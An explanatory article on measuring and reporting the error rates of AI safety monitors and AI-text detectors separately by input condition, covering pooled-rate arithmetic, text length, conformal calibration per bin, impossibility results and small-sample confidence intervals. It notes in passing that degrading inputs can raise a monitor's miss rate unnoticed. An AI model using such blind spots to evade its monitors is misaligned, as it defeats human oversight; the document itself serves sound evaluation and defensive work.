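# Reporting the error rates of AI output monitors and classifiers separately for each input condition

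## Error rates, conditions, and what a single figure hides

A monitor is a program that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and flags those that someone should review or block. Many monitors are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples for this task. Others are general language models with a prompt describing what to look for, and some are probes, small classifiers that work on another model's internal activations rather than on its text. Companies use monitors to catch harmful answers and screen conversations for misuse. Schools, publishers and online platforms use them to recognise machine-written text or synthetic images.

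Every monitor makes mistakes more often on some kinds of input than on others. Its error rate varies with the input's length, language and subject, and with any damage to the file before it reaches the monitor. An overall error rate averages across these conditions, so it can look acceptable even when the monitor fails almost completely on one kind of input. Reporting a separate error rate for each kind of input shows such failures.

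### From a score to a flag

Most monitors compute a score for each item and flag every item that scores above a set threshold. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, describes a simple detector that computes a statistic for each token (a word or fragment of a word), averages it over the whole text, and labels the text "machine" when the average exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also mislabels more human writing.

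Two error rates describe the result. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless (or human-made) items that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of items it should flag but doesn't. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate, which many papers call recall. Doctors call the detection rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity". The two error rates have different denominators, so each measures performance on only one kind of item.

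An error rate also depends on the unit being classified. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of code that a language model has written or altered. They used 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as entirely human. The detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files, depending on how it combined its evidence. When it classified individual lines in the same files, it wrongly flagged 17.33% of the lines. The file-level figure is therefore the wrong one to quote for a tool that highlights lines.

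A monitor's error rate depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows this with monitors that read users' prompts. The experimenters set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the harmless messages from a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because the two sets of messages differ in several ways, including language (79% of the LMSYS messages are in English, against 46% of the WildChat messages). It does show that a 1% false-positive rate does not fully describe a threshold unless the report also specifies the messages used to measure it.

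Somebody who receives a flag usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, and it depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all items that ought to be flagged. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens users' messages (not AI replies) for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English messages about social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access, the service detected 92.5% of the harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half of the test messages were harmful, and precision was 95.7%. At a base rate of 1%, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 18%. The lower base rate alone causes this drop, though ordinary traffic may well produce fewer false alarms because the harmless test messages were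 deliberately hard.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, it does not depend on the base rate, which makes it popular for comparing models. But it can't replace the error rates. In Tuzhykov's test, the service's risk score ranked the English gambling-harm cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Because the score separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones, these errors came from the rule that turned scores into actions.

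Error rates can also differ between groups when AUROC is similar. In *meval*, which describes a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) examined a chest X-ray classifier. They found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for the verdict "no finding", but a significant difference in how often the classifier wrongly returned that verdict. The classifier ranked cases about equally well in each group, but the single threshold fell at different points in the groups' score distributions.

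### Conditions that a monitor can and cannot observe

A condition is a property of the input, such as length, language, compression, subject or source, that an evaluator uses to divide the results. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) expresses this division formally. The overall miss rate is the probability that a bad item scores below the threshold, and the miss rate within a group is the same probability computed only over that group's members. Computing a metric group by group is called disaggregated evaluation. For monitors, the groups are conditions, and the result is a per-condition error rate, as opposed to the pooled error rate over all items.

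Error rates can differ widely between input conditions. *How Short Is Too Short?* reports that Binoculars, a widely used detector of AI-written text, flagged 29.4% of ten-token human texts at a threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The study therefore writes the false-positive rate as a function of both threshold and text length. Xu and colleagues found that their code detector's false-positive rate in the worst programming language was an order of magnitude above the aggregate rate, which they regard as a disadvantage for people who write in less common languages.

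Length and programming language have a practical advantage because the monitor, or a few lines of code in front of it, can detect them in the input when it makes a decision. The operator can then apply a different threshold to short texts, or return no verdict on them. Compression is mostly detectable too, since a file's format and current settings can be inspected, although an earlier round of compression may leave no record. Identifying natural language is a little less reliable, because a language identifier can misclassify a five-word message or one that mixes two languages, which puts the item in the wrong condition.

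A text does not show who wrote it or which model produced it. The code detector of Xu and colleagues receives only the file, without commit history or information about how the code was generated. Tuzhykov could report results separately for each model that wrote the test messages because he had commissioned them. The service detected 93.6% of the harmful cases from Claude, 89.5% of those from Gemini and 67.9% of those from Qwen, though the Qwen figure is rough because that set had only 28 harmful cases. A platform receiving such messages would not know which of these rates applies. It could use the results only as a range, and the detection rate for a model outside the test may be lower still.

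Whether a condition is observable depends partly on where the monitor is used. The company that runs a chatbot knows which of its models wrote a reply, but a teacher holding a printed essay does not know which model may have written it. The company may therefore be able to use a table of results to choose a threshold for each condition, while the teacher can use the same table only to see how high the error rate could be.

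### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The connection between pooled and per-condition rates is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose that every item belongs to exactly one condition. The false positives in the whole test set are the false positives in condition 1, plus those in condition 2, and so on. Dividing by the total number of harmless items gives

pooled false-positive rate = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

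where FPR₁ is the false-positive rate within condition 1 and w₁ is the share of *harmless* items that fall in condition 1. For misses the formula has the same shape, but the weights are shares of the *bad* items:

pooled miss rate = v₁ × MR₁ + v₂ × MR₂ + …

The identity holds exactly for any monitor and test set. AUROC has no such formula, because a pooled AUROC also depends on comparisons between bad items from one condition and harmless items from another, which any average of the within-condition values leaves out.

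For example, a hypothetical monitor receives both clean inputs and degraded ones, which have lost information or quality through truncation, compression, noise or re-recording. Its false-positive rate is 0.5% on clean inputs and 12% on degraded ones, and its miss rate is 5% on clean inputs and 60% on degraded ones.

| | Clean inputs | Degraded inputs | Pooled, 10% degraded | Pooled, 50% degraded |
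|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 12% | 1.65% | 6.25% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 32.5% |

For example, a monitor might be tested on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 bad items, with a tenth of each class degraded. It wrongly flags 45 of the 9,000 clean harmless items (0.5%) and 120 of the 1,000 degraded ones (12%), for a pooled false-positive rate of 1.65%. It misses 45 of the 900 clean bad items (5%) and 60 of the 100 degraded ones (60%), for a pooled miss rate of 10.5%. A developer could publish the two pooled figures in good faith. But if half of a customer's harmless inputs and half of the bad ones were degraded, the same monitor would have a false-positive rate of 6.25% and a miss rate of 32.5%.

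The share of degraded files often differs between bad and harmless items. If people degrade their files to evade the monitor, half of the bad items may be degraded while the share among harmless items stays at a tenth. The false-positive rate then remains 1.65% but the miss rate rises to 32.5%, so an operator who tracked only false positives would not notice the change.

A reader also cannot work out the rate for each condition from the pooled rate. The invented monitor has a pooled rate of 1.65%, but so would a monitor with a rate of 1.65% in both conditions, or one that never errs on clean inputs and flags 16.5% of harmless degraded ones. The rarer a condition is, the less its error rate affects the pooled rate. If a condition accounts for 1% of the harmless items, the monitor could flag every one of them and add only one percentage point to the pooled rate.

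Pooled error rates can also mislead buyers who compare monitors. A rival to the monitor with the published 1.65% false-positive rate could have lower rates in both conditions, at 0.4% on clean inputs and 10% on degraded ones. If its developer tests it on a set that is half degraded, its pooled rate is 5.2%, about three times the published figure. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and a buyer cannot detect it without the per-condition rates.

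Tuzhykov's results give a real example of the weighted average. Of his 1,179 harmful messages, 814 came from perpetrators, 258 from victims describing a harm in progress, and 107 from third parties reporting one. The service missed 4.9% of the perpetrators' messages, 10.1% of the victims' and 36.4% of the third-party reports. Overall, it missed 105 messages, or 8.9%. Third-party reports made up 9% of the harmful messages but 37% of the misses. If a platform used the service mainly on a channel where bystanders report trouble, so that third-party reports made up 60% of the harmful messages and the other two roles 20% each, the formula would give a miss rate of about 25%.

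These numbers warrant some caution because a company engaged by the vendor commissioned the study, language models wrote every test message, and Tuzhykov did not try the service's special settings for reports of harm. The same calculation works for any monitor with a table of per-condition rates and an estimate of how often each condition occurs locally.

Survey statisticians call this reweighting poststratification. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much of the web is machine-written, measures its detectors' false-positive rates on control crawls from the same population of web pages and breaks them down by the same cells it uses for poststratification. These rates differed substantially between cells and exceeded the 1% rate for which the researchers had set the thresholds on benchmark text. The paper measures misses on different data because, as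 with the two sets of weights above, false positives depend on the kind of human text being classified, while misses depend on the model that generated the machine text.

Reweighting assumes that the rate within each condition is the same in the new setting as it was in the test. If the local "degraded" files are much worse than the tester's, 12% and 60% are the wrong rates to reweight. Tuzhykov's breakdown by generating model is a reason for doubt here too. A platform can reweight his figures for its own mix of perpetrators, victims and bystanders, but it cannot correct in this way for the fact that language models wrote his texts, while its own users are mostly people.

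### The spectrum of patients

Medical researchers debated this problem decades before AI monitors existed. Clinicians are taught that predictive values (precision, in the terms used above) change with the prevalence of a disease, while sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of the test. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein challenged how researchers were measuring those supposedly fixed properties. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) recounts their observation that a clinical study may misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The review gives the example of a pregnancy test, which looks excellent in an antenatal clinic, where nearly every woman is either clearly pregnant or clearly not. The same test looks worse in the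 wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also work through a hypothetical case. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. In one report, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, measured on 40 infected patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls at an orthopaedic clinic. With those figures, a positive result would be right 78% of the time. In another report, from the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%, and a positive result would be right 50% of the time. Both calculations use the correct base rate, but the 78% is too high because the error rates behind it were measured on people who were easier to tell apart than the doctor's own patients.

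Later writers named the phenomenon "spectrum bias". In 2002 Stephanie Mulherin and William Miller raised the choice of word in a paper titled *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* There is a practical reason to prefer "effect". A better study would remove a bias, but a test's performance really does vary between subgroups, so it makes sense to report it by subgroup. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because they consider the variation inherent. "Bias" still seems right for the mistake of taking an average from one mix of patients and applying it to another. *Spectrum bias*, a paper for general practitioners, criticizes this reliance on averages, because doctors need to know how a test performs in their patient's subgroup and studies tend to give them weighted averages over broad populations.

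Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 92 systematic reviews. In the quarter of studies where the disease was most common, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high as in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. Sensitivity and specificity are defined independently of prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that prevalence stands in for the mix of patients, because a clinic with many cases also tends to have sicker ones, though imperfect reference standards may contribute. Of the 92 reviews, 14 discussed the spectrum effect and 7 broke down their results by prevalence. An AI monitor's operator has the same reason to be wary when the base rate in use is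 far from the base rate in the test, because the items themselves have probably changed too.

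## Theory: why error rates change with the condition, and what can be guaranteed

A monitor with one fixed threshold has different error rates in different conditions because the condition changes the scores. Harmless items may score higher on average in one condition than in another, or their scores may be more spread out, and either change puts more of them above the threshold. Suppose that the harmless scores in some condition roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the monitor flags every score above τ. The false-positive rate in that condition is then

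FPR = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Only the gap between the mean and the threshold matters, counted in standard deviations. A 1% rate needs a gap of 2.33. If a condition raises all harmless scores by one standard deviation, the gap shrinks to 1.33 and the false-positive rate becomes 9.2%. If it doubles the spread without moving the mean, the gap is 1.16 and the rate is 12.2%.

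A condition that lowers harmless scores by one standard deviation cuts the false positive rate to about 0.04%. This is no gain if the condition also lowers the scores of bad items, because the monitor then misses more of them. The miss rate is Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁), where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the bad items' scores, and it rises as μ₁ falls.

### Text length under a fixed threshold

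In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan predict how much error rates change with text length for the averaged per-token scores described earlier. An average over ten tokens varies more from text to text than an average over 200. If the score for a single token has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ on human text, the average over n tokens has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀/√(ρn). The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, accounts for overlapping evidence from neighbouring tokens.

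A threshold with false-positive rate a on texts of n₀ tokens lies z standard deviations above the human mean, where z is the normal quantile for 1 − a (2.33 when a is 1%). Its distance from the mean is therefore zσ₀/√(ρn₀). On texts of n tokens that distance stays the same, but one standard deviation is now σ₀/√(ρn). Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation leaves z√(n/n₀), so

FPR at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

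A nominal rate of 1% becomes 5.0% at half the original length and 12.2% at a quarter. The quarter-length figure matches the example of doubled spread above, because an average over a quarter of the tokens has twice the standard deviation. If the developer set the threshold on 200-token texts, the formula gives 30.1% at ten tokens. σ₀ and ρ cancel, so a customer who knows the nominal rate and the text length used to set the threshold can do the calculation without access to the detector.

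Janga and Zhan checked the formula on simulated scores that satisfy its assumptions. The threshold set for 200-token texts flagged 29.5% of ten-token human texts and 52.5% of ten-token machine texts. With a new threshold set for ten-token texts, the false-positive rate returned to 1.0% and detection fell to 4.3%. Most of the apparent detection at ten tokens had come from using a threshold that flagged many human and machine texts alike.

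The formula also assumes that the human mean is the same at every length, and for some detectors it isn't. One simple detector scores a text by its log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a language model finds each token on average. In the data of Janga and Zhan, human texts had a mean score of −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at ten, probably because the model has little context for predicting the first words of a passage. The general formula has a second term for this shift:

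FPR at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn) × (μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n))/σ₀)

When the human mean is lower at length n than at n₀, the second term is positive and lowers the rate, sometimes by more than the wider spread raises it. For the log-likelihood detector, a threshold with a 5% rate at 200 tokens has a predicted rate of about 2.5% at ten tokens, whereas the stable-mean formula gives 36%.

Detection gets worse, however, because the mean score of machine texts also falls, from −3.00 to −5.35. Under the fitted normal curves, the 200-token threshold catches about 31% of machine texts at 200 tokens and about 1% at ten. A new threshold for ten-token texts would raise the detection rate there only to about 3%, because the human and machine means are just 0.13 apart at that length and the scores are far more spread out. For the Binoculars detector, the mean score of human texts stays flat across lengths,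 and the false-positive rate on short texts did rise steeply, though to somewhat less than the formula predicts. Predicting which error rate will worsen on short inputs therefore requires knowing how the mean score changes with length.

Scores that are not averages can behave differently. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that check a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold. Each additional step can only add to the chance of an alarm, so long harmless answers may well draw more false alarms than short ones. The safety score may also depend on the step at which the monitor computes it, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their single threshold does not account for this.

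### The minimum length for a given detection rate

The same model gives the number of tokens that a detector needs. To have false-positive rate a at length n, the threshold must lie zσ₀/√(ρn) above the human mean. To reach the desired detection rate, the machine mean μ₁ must lie a further yσ₁/√(ρn) above the threshold, where y is the normal quantile for that rate (0.84 for 80%). The difference between the two means has to cover both distances. Solving for n gives

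n* = (1/ρ) × ((zσ₀ + yσ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))²

In the simulation, σ₀ and σ₁ were 1, the means were 0.25 apart and ρ was about 0.54. For 80% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives 298 tokens, and 300 was the shortest tested length that reached that detection rate. Halving the separation would quadruple the requirement to nearly 1,200 tokens. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the requirement from 298 to about 460 tokens.

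The formula requires a score that averages over tokens and is roughly normally distributed, with means, standard deviations and ρ that do not depend on length. Real scores can violate the last condition badly. *How Short Is Too Short?* estimates from its fits at 200 tokens that the log-likelihood detector needs about 1,100 tokens for 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate. The fits at ten tokens imply about 600 times that length, or 6,000 tokens. Because the estimate depends so much on the length used for the fit, it is a rough guide at best. The 1,100 figure is more credible because it extrapolates less far, but it is still well beyond the longest texts in the study.

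### Calibration within bins

An operator can set a threshold for each condition directly from data, without relying on the normal curve. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that guarantees error rates by ranking new items among old ones.

The operator divides the possible inputs into bins, such as texts of up to 20 tokens, of 21 to 50 tokens, and so on. For each bin the operator collects a calibration set of m items that are known to be harmless, and the monitor scores them. When a new item arrives, the monitor finds its bin, counts the calibration items there that score at least as high, and computes

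p = (1 + that count)/(m + 1)

The detector flags a text if p is at most a, the target false-positive rate. With 199 human texts in the bin and a target of 5%, it flags a new text when no more than nine of the 199 score at least as high, since (1 + 9)/200 is 5%.

The proof that this works assumes only that a harmless new item and the calibration items in its bin are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If we sort the scores of the new item and the m calibration items from highest to lowest, breaking ties at random, the new item is equally likely to land in each of the m + 1 places. Its p-value is at least its place divided by m + 1 (and exactly that if there are no ties). It can therefore be flagged only if it lands in one of the top a(m + 1) places, and the probability of that is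 at most a. In the example, it must land in the top 10 of 200 places. The argument uses only the items in one bin, so it holds separately in every bin.

The proof does not require the score to distinguish machine texts from human ones. A monitor that scored texts at random would also have a false-positive rate of at most 5% in every bin, but it would detect at most 5% of the machine texts. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that withholds a verdict in bins where the detection rate is too low.

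The general construction predates AI-text detection. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives it for any division of items into categories. These categories can depend on an item's true label as well as its visible properties, so an operator can also calibrate on harmful items and hold the miss rate at a target. A single threshold per bin usually can't keep both the false-positive rate and the miss rate low. Calibrating on harmful items is also riskier, because the guarantee covers only future items of the same kind, and people trying to evade a monitor have an incentive to produce different ones.

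Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied binned calibration to detectors of AI-written text. They divide human texts into length intervals and set each interval's threshold at the score in position (1 − a)(m + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest, which is equivalent to the p-value rule. They binned by length because of the shifted mean described above. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a threshold from the pooled texts was too high for short ones and missed short machine texts. On their RealDet collection, with a 1% false positive target, Binoculars detected 86.3% of machine texts with a threshold for each interval and 80.8% with one pooled threshold. Janga and Zhan use the same construction and credit it to them.

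A comparison with other calibration methods suggests that the ranking step matters. *ConformalGuard* (2026) examines language models used as classifiers, such as phishing filters. The usual recalibration methods, such as temperature scaling, make a model's probabilities right on average but don't guarantee the false-positive rate at a particular threshold. With a 1% target and test data that resembled the calibration data, conformal thresholds stayed within the target, while the alternatives missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. With Claude as the classifier, the alternatives overshot by up to 3.0 points.

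The guarantee for each bin is still an average over the inputs in it. A bin that runs from 10 to 100 tokens has the same weakness as a pooled threshold, with too many false positives at one end and too few at the other. Binning by length also doesn't correct for differences between subjects. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that Janga and Zhan calibrated on a mix of sources flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a similar pattern when checking model answers, where a single threshold missed its target on hard prompts and was stricter than necessary on easy ones.

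An operator who wants the guarantee has to fix the bins beforehand. If each new text is instead ranked among the m calibration texts nearest to it in length, the proof fails, because the new text's length determines which texts it is compared with, and it is no longer interchangeable with them.

### The size of the calibration set

The smallest p-value the ranking method can produce is 1/(m + 1), which occurs when a new item outscores the whole calibration set. A bin therefore needs at least 19 harmless items before anything in it can be flagged at a 5% target, 99 at a 1% target, and 999 at a 0.1% target.

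Meeting the minimum does not make the rate accurate. The proof averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over new items, while an operator usually draws one set and keeps the resulting thresholds. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring items, the threshold will be too low for as long as it is in use. Janga and Zhan simulated 200 calibration sets of each size for 50-token texts, with these results:

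| Harmless items in the bin | Mean realised false-positive rate | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no valid threshold | – |
| 100 | 0.93% | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.94% | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 1.05% | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 1.03% | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 1.00% | 0.64% to 1.37% |

Every mean is close to 1%, as the theory requires, but an operator with 100 items could easily have a monitor whose true rate is 3%. When there are no ties, the true rate follows a beta distribution, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as a(1 − a)/(m + 2). For a 1% target, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 100 items and 0.3 points with 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many items.

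*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration items are enough for most purposes. That seems reasonable for a target error rate of 10%, where the standard deviation with 1,000 items is about a tenth of the target, but at a 1% target it is nearly a third of the target. Each bin needs its own 1,000 items, so a monitor with ten bins would need 10,000 harmless items.

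With many bins, the true error rate in some will exceed the target by chance. If each bin is calibrated on 1,000 items with a 1% target, the true rate in any one bin is above 1% in about 46% of calibrations. With ten independent bins, at least one is above 1% almost every time, although often by very little.

An operator can instead ask for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the true rate below the target for the calibration set actually used. Vovk gives the condition. If the monitor flags an item when at most k calibration items score at least as high, the chance that its true rate exceeds a is no more than the chance of k or fewer successes in m trials with success probability a. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, 1,000 items allow k = 4, which amounts to calibrating at 0.5% instead of 1%. With fewer than 299 items, no threshold that flags anything can give this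 assurance.

The stricter threshold makes the monitor miss more of the outputs it should flag. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two guarantees on step-by-step solutions to math problems, where the monitor had to flag incorrect solutions. Both versions kept false alarms within their respective limits, but the version with only the average guarantee caught more incorrect solutions.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) measures this trade-off for software that confirms from video that a surgeon has reached the "critical view of safety", a check on the anatomy during gallbladder removal. With separate calibration for each group of videos, the system exceeded the error limit for at least one group in 19% to 32% of resampled calibrations. A rule with a high-probability guarantee protects against this, but on the test videos it confirmed only 6 of the 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11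 under the group-wise rule. The loss is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is uncertain because the numbers are small.

### Why no guarantee covers every input

When a detector flags a student's essay, the student cares about the error rate for similar essays. Finer bins come closer to giving that rate, and the ideal would be a guarantee for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close a method can come to that ideal.

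No useful monitor can guarantee a low false positive rate for every harmless input without assumptions about the population. Suppose a monitor guarantees that, in any population, each harmless input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. For any harmful input x, there could be a second population that is identical except that x and its closest neighbours are harmless. If that neighbourhood is small enough, a calibration set will almost never contain anything from it, so the calibration data look the same in both populations and the monitor must treat x the same way in both. The guarantee limits the chance of flagging x to 1% in the second population, so the same limit applies in the first, where x is harmful. This argument works for nearly every x, so the monitor detects only about 1% of harmful items and is useless.

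Vovk proved a version of this impossibility result, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives it from the theory of statistical tests. The exception is an input that recurs often, such as a stock phrase, because a calibration set can contain many copies of it. Texts longer than a few words can also recur, but usually with too small a probability to help.

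Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. An easy way to meet it is to hold the overall error rate at a × δ. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, dividing the overall rate by the group's share gives at most a. Limiting the false-positive rate to 1% in every group that makes up at least 10% of harmless inputs would therefore require an overall rate of 0.1%. In Janga and Zhan's simulated example at 200 tokens, lowering the overall rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut detection from about 61% to 31% under the normal model.

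Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. Their theorem concerns the width of prediction intervals for a numerical outcome, but a monitor can illustrate the reason. If a monitor's overall false-positive rate is 1%, we can form a group from the harmless inputs it flags and enough other harmless inputs to make up 10% of all harmless inputs. The false-positive rate in this group is 10%. A guarantee for all possible groups must cover groups like this one, even though nobody would have thought to ask about them.

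Guarantees become feasible again when the operator names the groups in advance. Separate bins are the simplest case, but many useful conditions overlap. For example, a short Spanish message about medicine belongs to a length band, a language and a subject. Binning by every combination of six length bands, ten languages and five subjects gives 300 cells. A 1% target would require at least 99 harmless items in each cell, or 29,700 in total.

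Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, obtain a guarantee for each of the 21 groups without filling the 300 cells. An item's threshold is the sum of one adjustment for each group it belongs to. They fit the adjustments by quantile regression, which sets the thresholds so that a chosen fraction of the scores lies above them. Because each group has its own adjustment, the best fit leaves a fraction a of the scores in each group above their thresholds, apart from scores that exactly equal their thresholds. The fit includes the new item along with the calibration items, so by the same exchangeability argument as before, a harmless new item is no more likely than the others in its group to score above its threshold.

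For K groups and n calibration items, the false-positive rate in a group that makes up a share s of the harmless items satisfies

a − K/((n + 1)s) ≤ FPR in the group ≤ a

The upper limit always holds, but the lower limit holds only if the scores vary continuously. With 21 groups and 100,000 calibration items, a 1% target gives an error rate between 0.58% and 1% for a group that makes up 5% of the items. With 10,000 items, the lower limit is below zero, so the formula no longer rules out a threshold that is much stricter than necessary. A randomized version of the method achieves the target rate exactly.

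The guarantee covers Spanish messages as a group and short messages as a group, but it covers short Spanish messages only if the operator adds them as a separate group. Like the binned guarantee, it averages over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a high-probability guarantee for overlapping groups, in which the deviation from the target shrinks with the square root of the number of items per group. No method can improve on that rate, so rare conditions remain hard to calibrate.

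A guarantee for each group still holds when the proportions of the groups change. If the false-positive rate is at most 1% in every group, it is at most 1% for any mixture of them, because the pooled rate is a weighted average. But the guarantee no longer applies if the items within a group change. Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars to a 1% false-positive target on single sources, including BBC News articles and academic abstracts, and then tested it on other collections. The false-positive rates were generally higher than when they calibrated it on texts from many domains.

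## Estimating an error rate within one condition

An evaluator estimates the error rate in one condition from a sample of labelled items, and that sample is often small. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, reports a false-positive rate of 0.42% for a monitor that reads Chinese prompts before they reach a language model. The test set has 607 prompts, including questions about criminal law and compliance in which harmless users mention dangerous subjects. Only the 238 harmless prompts count towards the false-positive rate, and the monitor flagged one of them. A second false alarm would have doubled the rate to 0.84%.

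A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true error rate, calculated by a method that should capture that rate in 95% of repeated samples. For one error in 238 items, an exact calculation gives about 0.01% to 2.3%. The sample is large enough to show that Chen's monitor improves on an older classifier, which flagged 14 of the same 238 prompts (5.88%, with an interval of roughly 3.5% to 9.6%), but not that the monitor flags fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. Chen also adapted another model that flagged none of the 238, but a difference of one prompt is no reason to prefer it.

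Splitting the 238 prompts evenly over five conditions would leave about 48 in each. The condition with the false alarm would have an observed rate of 2.1%, with an exact interval of 0.05% to 11%. The other four would have observed rates of zero, but a true rate of 6% would still produce no false alarms in 48 prompts about 5% of the time.

Chen describes a live monitor that runs a fast classifier and sends a prompt on to a larger model when the classifier's confidence is below 0.70. The monitor flagged none of 48 harmless prompts, which Chen reports as a rate of 0.00% with no interval. In an offline test with the same 0.70 setting, the system flagged six of 238 harmless prompts, or 2.52%. A monitor with that rate would flag none of 48 harmless prompts about 29% of the time. The live version computes its fast score a little differently, so its true rate may be lower, but 48 prompts are too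 few to show that.

### Confidence intervals near zero

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, relies on a normal approximation. For x errors in n items, with an observed rate p̂ = x/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For Chen's result, this gives an interval of −0.4% to 1.2%. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. If the sample contains no errors, the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, as if the monitor could never make an error.

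Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the Wald interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 items, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, where the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592. The interval always misses the true rate when a sample has no errors, so at 592 items it misses in every sample with zero or one error, about 20% of all samples. Collecting more items doesn't reliably solve the problem, because similar drops recur at larger sizes.

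The Wilson interval avoids most of this by using the standard error at each possible true rate instead of at the observed one. It includes every p for which the gap between p̂ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± (1.96/(n + 3.84)) × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96)

For one error in 238, the result is 0.07% to 2.34%, the interval that Chen reports.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which x or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more errors would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Brown and colleagues consider it wastefully conservative because the actual figure can be well above 95%, which means the interval is wider than necessary.

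Wilson's interval also has a weakness when the true rate is very close to zero. At a true rate of about 0.18/n, it contains that rate only 84% of the time in large samples, because about 16% of samples contain an error and a single error puts the lower limit above the true rate. This problem does not affect the upper limit, which shows users how bad a monitor could be. For Chen's result, the two upper limits are nearly identical, at 2.34% and 2.32%. Wilson is a sensible default for a table of conditions. Clopper–Pearson suits a developer who promises a maximum error rate, since its guarantee holds at every true rate.

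### Samples without errors

There is a convenient shortcut for a sample that contains no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent items produce no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided that n was above 30. For 48 items, the rule gives 6.25%, while the exact limit is 6.05%.

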